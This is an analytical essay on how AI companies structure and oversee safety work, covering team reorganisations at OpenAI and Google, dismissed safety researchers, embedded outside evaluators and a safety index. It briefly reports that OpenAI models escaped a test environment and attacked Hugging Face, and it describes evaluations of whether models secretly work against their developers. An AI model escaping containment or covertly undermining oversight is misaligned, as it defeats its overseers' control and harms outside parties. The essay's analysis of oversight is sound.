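OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. On 17 August 2026 The Next Web, following the *Financial Times*, reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. Weeks before the team was disbanded, OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment, reached the open internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models.

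OpenAI denied the report the next day. In an update to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026), a spokesperson says that the team still exists and that the company's research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all report to Jain. The Next Web added that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. The *Financial Times* did not withdraw its story.

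The two sides agree on most of the facts. Senior staff in existing teams now own the risks, divided by subject, and nobody appears to have lost a job. The two sides disagree about whether this arrangement still counts as a team. Constantin thinks the important loss is that no single team oversees all the risks.

How well this division works depends on Jain. Naming an owner for each subject is a good defence against diffusion of responsibility, but problems that span subjects could be missed. A model that escapes a test and then hacks another company is partly a cybersecurity problem and partly a failure of control, so each lead could reasonably expect another to handle it. If Jain has the time and staff to oversee all the subjects, the division could work better than one overstretched team. If she mostly receives separate reports, OpenAI has good specialists but nobody responsible for problems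 that span their subjects.

Staff also kept leaving. OpenAI's head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left in August, and *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit*, in Tom's Guide, calls her the latest in a string of departing safety leaders.

### Google moves its staff the other way

Google made the standard case for embedding safety teams with model developers in April 2024, when Pichai told employees in *Building for our AI future* that Responsible AI teams in the research division would join Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". He said the change would also make responsibility clearer.

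In September 2026 Google moved a team of roughly 90 people out of DeepMind and into global affairs, which handles lobbying and public policy. The team tests whether Google's models give help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and studies how chatbots affect users psychologically. *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (Drecksler, 2026), a summary of *Wall Street Journal* reporting, states that staff told managers the move would weaken their independence and let them see less of what the builders of Gemini, Google's main family of models, were doing. Some asked to join research groups staying in DeepMind, but managers turned them down. *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (Digitimes, 2026) also reports a worry that the move would make it harder for the team to spot cybersecurity threats in new models.

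Google replied that the staff would keep their access and resources, and that bringing its responsibility teams together would help them shape safety across all its products.

On paper the team gained some independence, since it no longer reports to the people who build Gemini. But that independence is worth much less if the team now depends on global affairs, whose staff defend the company in public. Suppose the team finds that a new model gives useful help with a nerve agent, in the same month that Google's lobbyists are telling a government that stricter testing rules are unnecessary. The team's new managers would have a reason to want the finding kept quiet, or at least described gently.

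The loss of access is harder to judge. A tester can keep full access to the systems and still miss the conversation in which a researcher mentions an odd result. But Google left safety researchers inside DeepMind, so the laboratory kept some of its expertise. The move was also part of much wider changes. A month earlier, Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) had reported that Hassabis would become chairman and that Jeff Dean, the chief scientist, was leaving to start a company. Google may have had many things other than safety in mind when it reorganized.

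Google said the benefit of one move was being "closer to the models" and the benefit of the opposite move was being "closer to each other". Both benefits are real, but a company can find one or the other in almost any reorganisation, so the stated reasons are weak evidence about which arrangement is safer.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

A few weeks after Google's move, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and had investigated the Hugging Face attack. Balesni had worked on the same investigation and was trying to get several companies to agree to keep their models monitorable, meaning that people can still read a model's written reasoning and use it to catch bad behaviour before it does harm.

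In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter of 8 October to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied leaking information or dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They said the company had been writing its rules for the investigation as it went along. Wang had held delegated access to an executive's email for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and, after opening a sensitive message by accident, had reported it within minutes. In a separate post, quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that managers had told him only that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and had put nothing in writing. He believed the real reason for his firing was his warnings about monitoring.

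OpenAI responded the next day that the three safety researchers it had fired had broken clear policies on sensitive information. In its statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said the breach went beyond what the letter described and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not described the breach and the researchers say they never learned the details. Companies have secrets worth protecting, and safety researchers can mishandle them like anyone else. OpenAI's claim that staff could disagree openly has some evidence behind it, since 394 of its employees had signed a petition about the pace of AI development that adopted one of Wang's terms.

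The effect on the remaining staff is the same whoever is right. An engineer who thinks of calling METR about a strange result now knows that three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute that involved contact with outside safety groups, but doesn't know which of their actions OpenAI objected to. The least risky choice for the engineer is to call nobody. The researchers asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside organisations, and a clear rule would help even if every dismissal was justified.

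Google had a comparable dispute in 2020 and 2021, when it lost both leaders of its Ethical AI team. Timnit Gebru left after managers objected to a paper on the risks of large language models. She said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Google then dismissed Margaret Mitchell for moving confidential files out of the company. In both companies, the people whose job was to find problems lacked the protection that a licence or a separate employer can give.

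### Outside assessors

An outside assessor doesn't depend on the developer for a career, though it may depend on the developer for access. During the summer Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the access of an employee, and on 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* sets out their tasks:

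- Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will run two assessments, one of alignment and one of monitoring, on OpenAI's largest training run of a type called reinforcement learning.
- Transluce will look for gaps in the tests that OpenAI uses to judge alignment after training.
- Goodfire will study models' internal workings during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

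Apollo's part involves six people working within OpenAI for four months and publishing two reports. They will test four claims, including that training did not reward models for undermining their developers and that models have not attempted this while OpenAI's staff were using them. For the first stage, they can use unreleased models, training data and records of suspicious behaviour.

The terms protect the findings fairly well in some ways. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a result is embarrassing, and Apollo can tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions. What Apollo learns from conversations with employees gets less protection. Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way, though Apollo may report a refusal to confirm. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat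 Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the programme falls short of what Altman promised.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, makes the criticism more specific in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Head Topics' copy of an NPR report. She says only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other people, that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

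The approved list is the most serious of these limits. An assessor would most want to hear from OpenAI's equivalents of the engineers who doubted Columbia's wing but had not reached the managers running the mission. After the October dismissals, few such employees are likely to start a conversation that their employer will join. Still, letting four outside groups look at unreleased models and training data is more than most safety staff in other industries could have expected from a company under no legal order to admit them. OpenAI did have reasons to act. It had agreed to independent assessments under an accord with the White House, and California sued it the same week, alleging 80 loss-of-control incidents.

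The assessors can inform the public but cannot stop a launch. In that respect they resemble America's National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, more than the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground planes.

### Who can stop a release

Anthropic has an official responsible for its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the version of the policy that took effect in October 2024, the officer had to approve decisions to train or release a model, based on tests of the model's dangerous abilities and safeguards. The officer also received staff reports of breaches of the policy and told the board about serious ones. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took the job that month.

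Like the accountable executive at an airline, the chief science officer can't say the decision was somebody else's, and he is senior enough to refuse. But he also helps build the models, so he is partly checking his own work, as a safety official at NASA's Johnson centre once had to do.

The officer also has to apply whatever policy the company has. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training more capable models if its safeguards were not ready, regardless of what competitors did. Kaplan himself defended the change, telling TIME that stopping alone would not help anyone while other developers carried on. He may be right, but the change also means that the official with the clearest power to stop a model is required to use that power in fewer cases.

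OpenAI gives a similar power to its Safety and Security Committee, which can delay a release until the company deals with a safety concern. The attorneys general of California and Delaware made the committee's authority one of their conditions for letting OpenAI restructure in 2025. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University and does not manage research or products at OpenAI, so he is more independent than Kaplan. He is also further from the work and depends on the staff to tell him what is wrong. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that he could not reveal whether the committee had ever held back a model, which makes its power difficult for outsiders to assess.

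Companies can also bypass such bodies. In 2024 the *New York Times* reported that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without waiting for approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft at first denied this, then confirmed it.

The table places five companies by how close their safety staff are to development and how independent the checks on them are. The placements are judgements based on public information, and those for Microsoft and Meta are based on older evidence than the rest.

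| Company | Access to development | Independent oversight |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | High. Safety researchers work alongside the people who train models. | Medium. One named officer approves releases but also leads science. The company has pledged to admit outside evaluators. |
| **OpenAI** | High for staff since July 2026, and partial for the four outside assessors. | Medium. A committee with an outside chair can delay a release, but safety staff report to a research executive. |
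| **Google** | Uncertain for the 90 staff in global affairs, and high for the safety researchers still in DeepMind. | Low to medium. The 90 no longer report to the model's builders, but they report to the unit that lobbies for the company. |
| **Microsoft** | Medium to high. Much of the work sits in product teams. | Low to medium. A central office is separate from those teams but is still part of the company. |
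| **Meta** | High on paper, because most of the Responsible AI team joined the product group in 2023. | Low. No outsider is known to have the power to stop a release. |

A company can combine the arrangements in the two columns, as the US Navy's reactor programme does. An AI developer could put its testers in the same room as its researchers and have an outside committee set the testers' pay and hear their objections. This would cost more than either arrangement alone and would sometimes delay a launch, which is presumably why it is rare.

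### Grading the companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) attempts a more systematic comparison. In July, seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies on risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Scores use the US grade-point scale, in which an A is worth 4 and an F is worth 0.

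Anthropic scored highest in the 2026 AI Safety Index with 2.66, a C+, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). No company earned an A in any category. In the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 *AI Safety Index* (2025), the same three scored 2.64, 2.10 and 1.76. Their order stayed the same, and the largest improvement, Google DeepMind's, was 0.25 points.

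Over the same period, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or removed earlier commitments to pause, according to reviewers cited in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Three of the four still scored higher on the index than a year before. The index combines many measures, so a company can gain marks by publishing more while giving up the promise that would have been hardest to keep.

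Companies also earn higher grades for openness. Reviewers used public documents and whatever the companies supplied, and NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* lists four that did not answer the institute's survey: Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI. Three of those four received an F. These three may have practices as bad as the grade suggests, or they may just be secretive, though reviewers can fairly assume the worst about a company that won't describe its safety work. Mistral, which lets anyone download its models, objected that the framework does not suit that way of developing AI.

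The index is better evidence about what companies commit to and disclose than about how their products behave. A hospital choosing a triage assistant could use it to see which developers publish safety policies, but not which model would recognise a failing airway. The July edition also came too early to cover the split of OpenAI's Preparedness work, Google's move or the outside assessors.

### What a reorganisation alone can show

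If two AI developers each put their safety team under the head of research, newspapers would print the same headline about both, but the effects on testing could be very different. At the first company, testing might move from ten days before launch to halfway through training, and two launches might slip in the following year while researchers fix what the testers found. At the second, testing might still begin ten days before launch, until the head of research asks the team to finish in three days.

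The organization chart shows who sets the testers' pay, who hears their objections first and who can overrule them. These facts matter most when a launch is at stake, and the inquiries into both space shuttle accidents covered them at length. They show what pressures a safety team will face, but not whether its members will give in to them or whether their tests are any good.

Outsiders would learn more from records of when testing began on each model, what access testers requested but did not get, how often developers delayed a launch for testing, and who approved exceptions. The largest developers could include some of this in the reports they already publish under California's SB 53. Apollo's reports may provide more if OpenAI confirms what its employees say.

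A single incident is a poor substitute for those records. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face before OpenAI split its Preparedness team, so the split can't have caused the attack. The attack also doesn't prove that the old arrangement was worse, because nobody knows how many similar failures the team had prevented.
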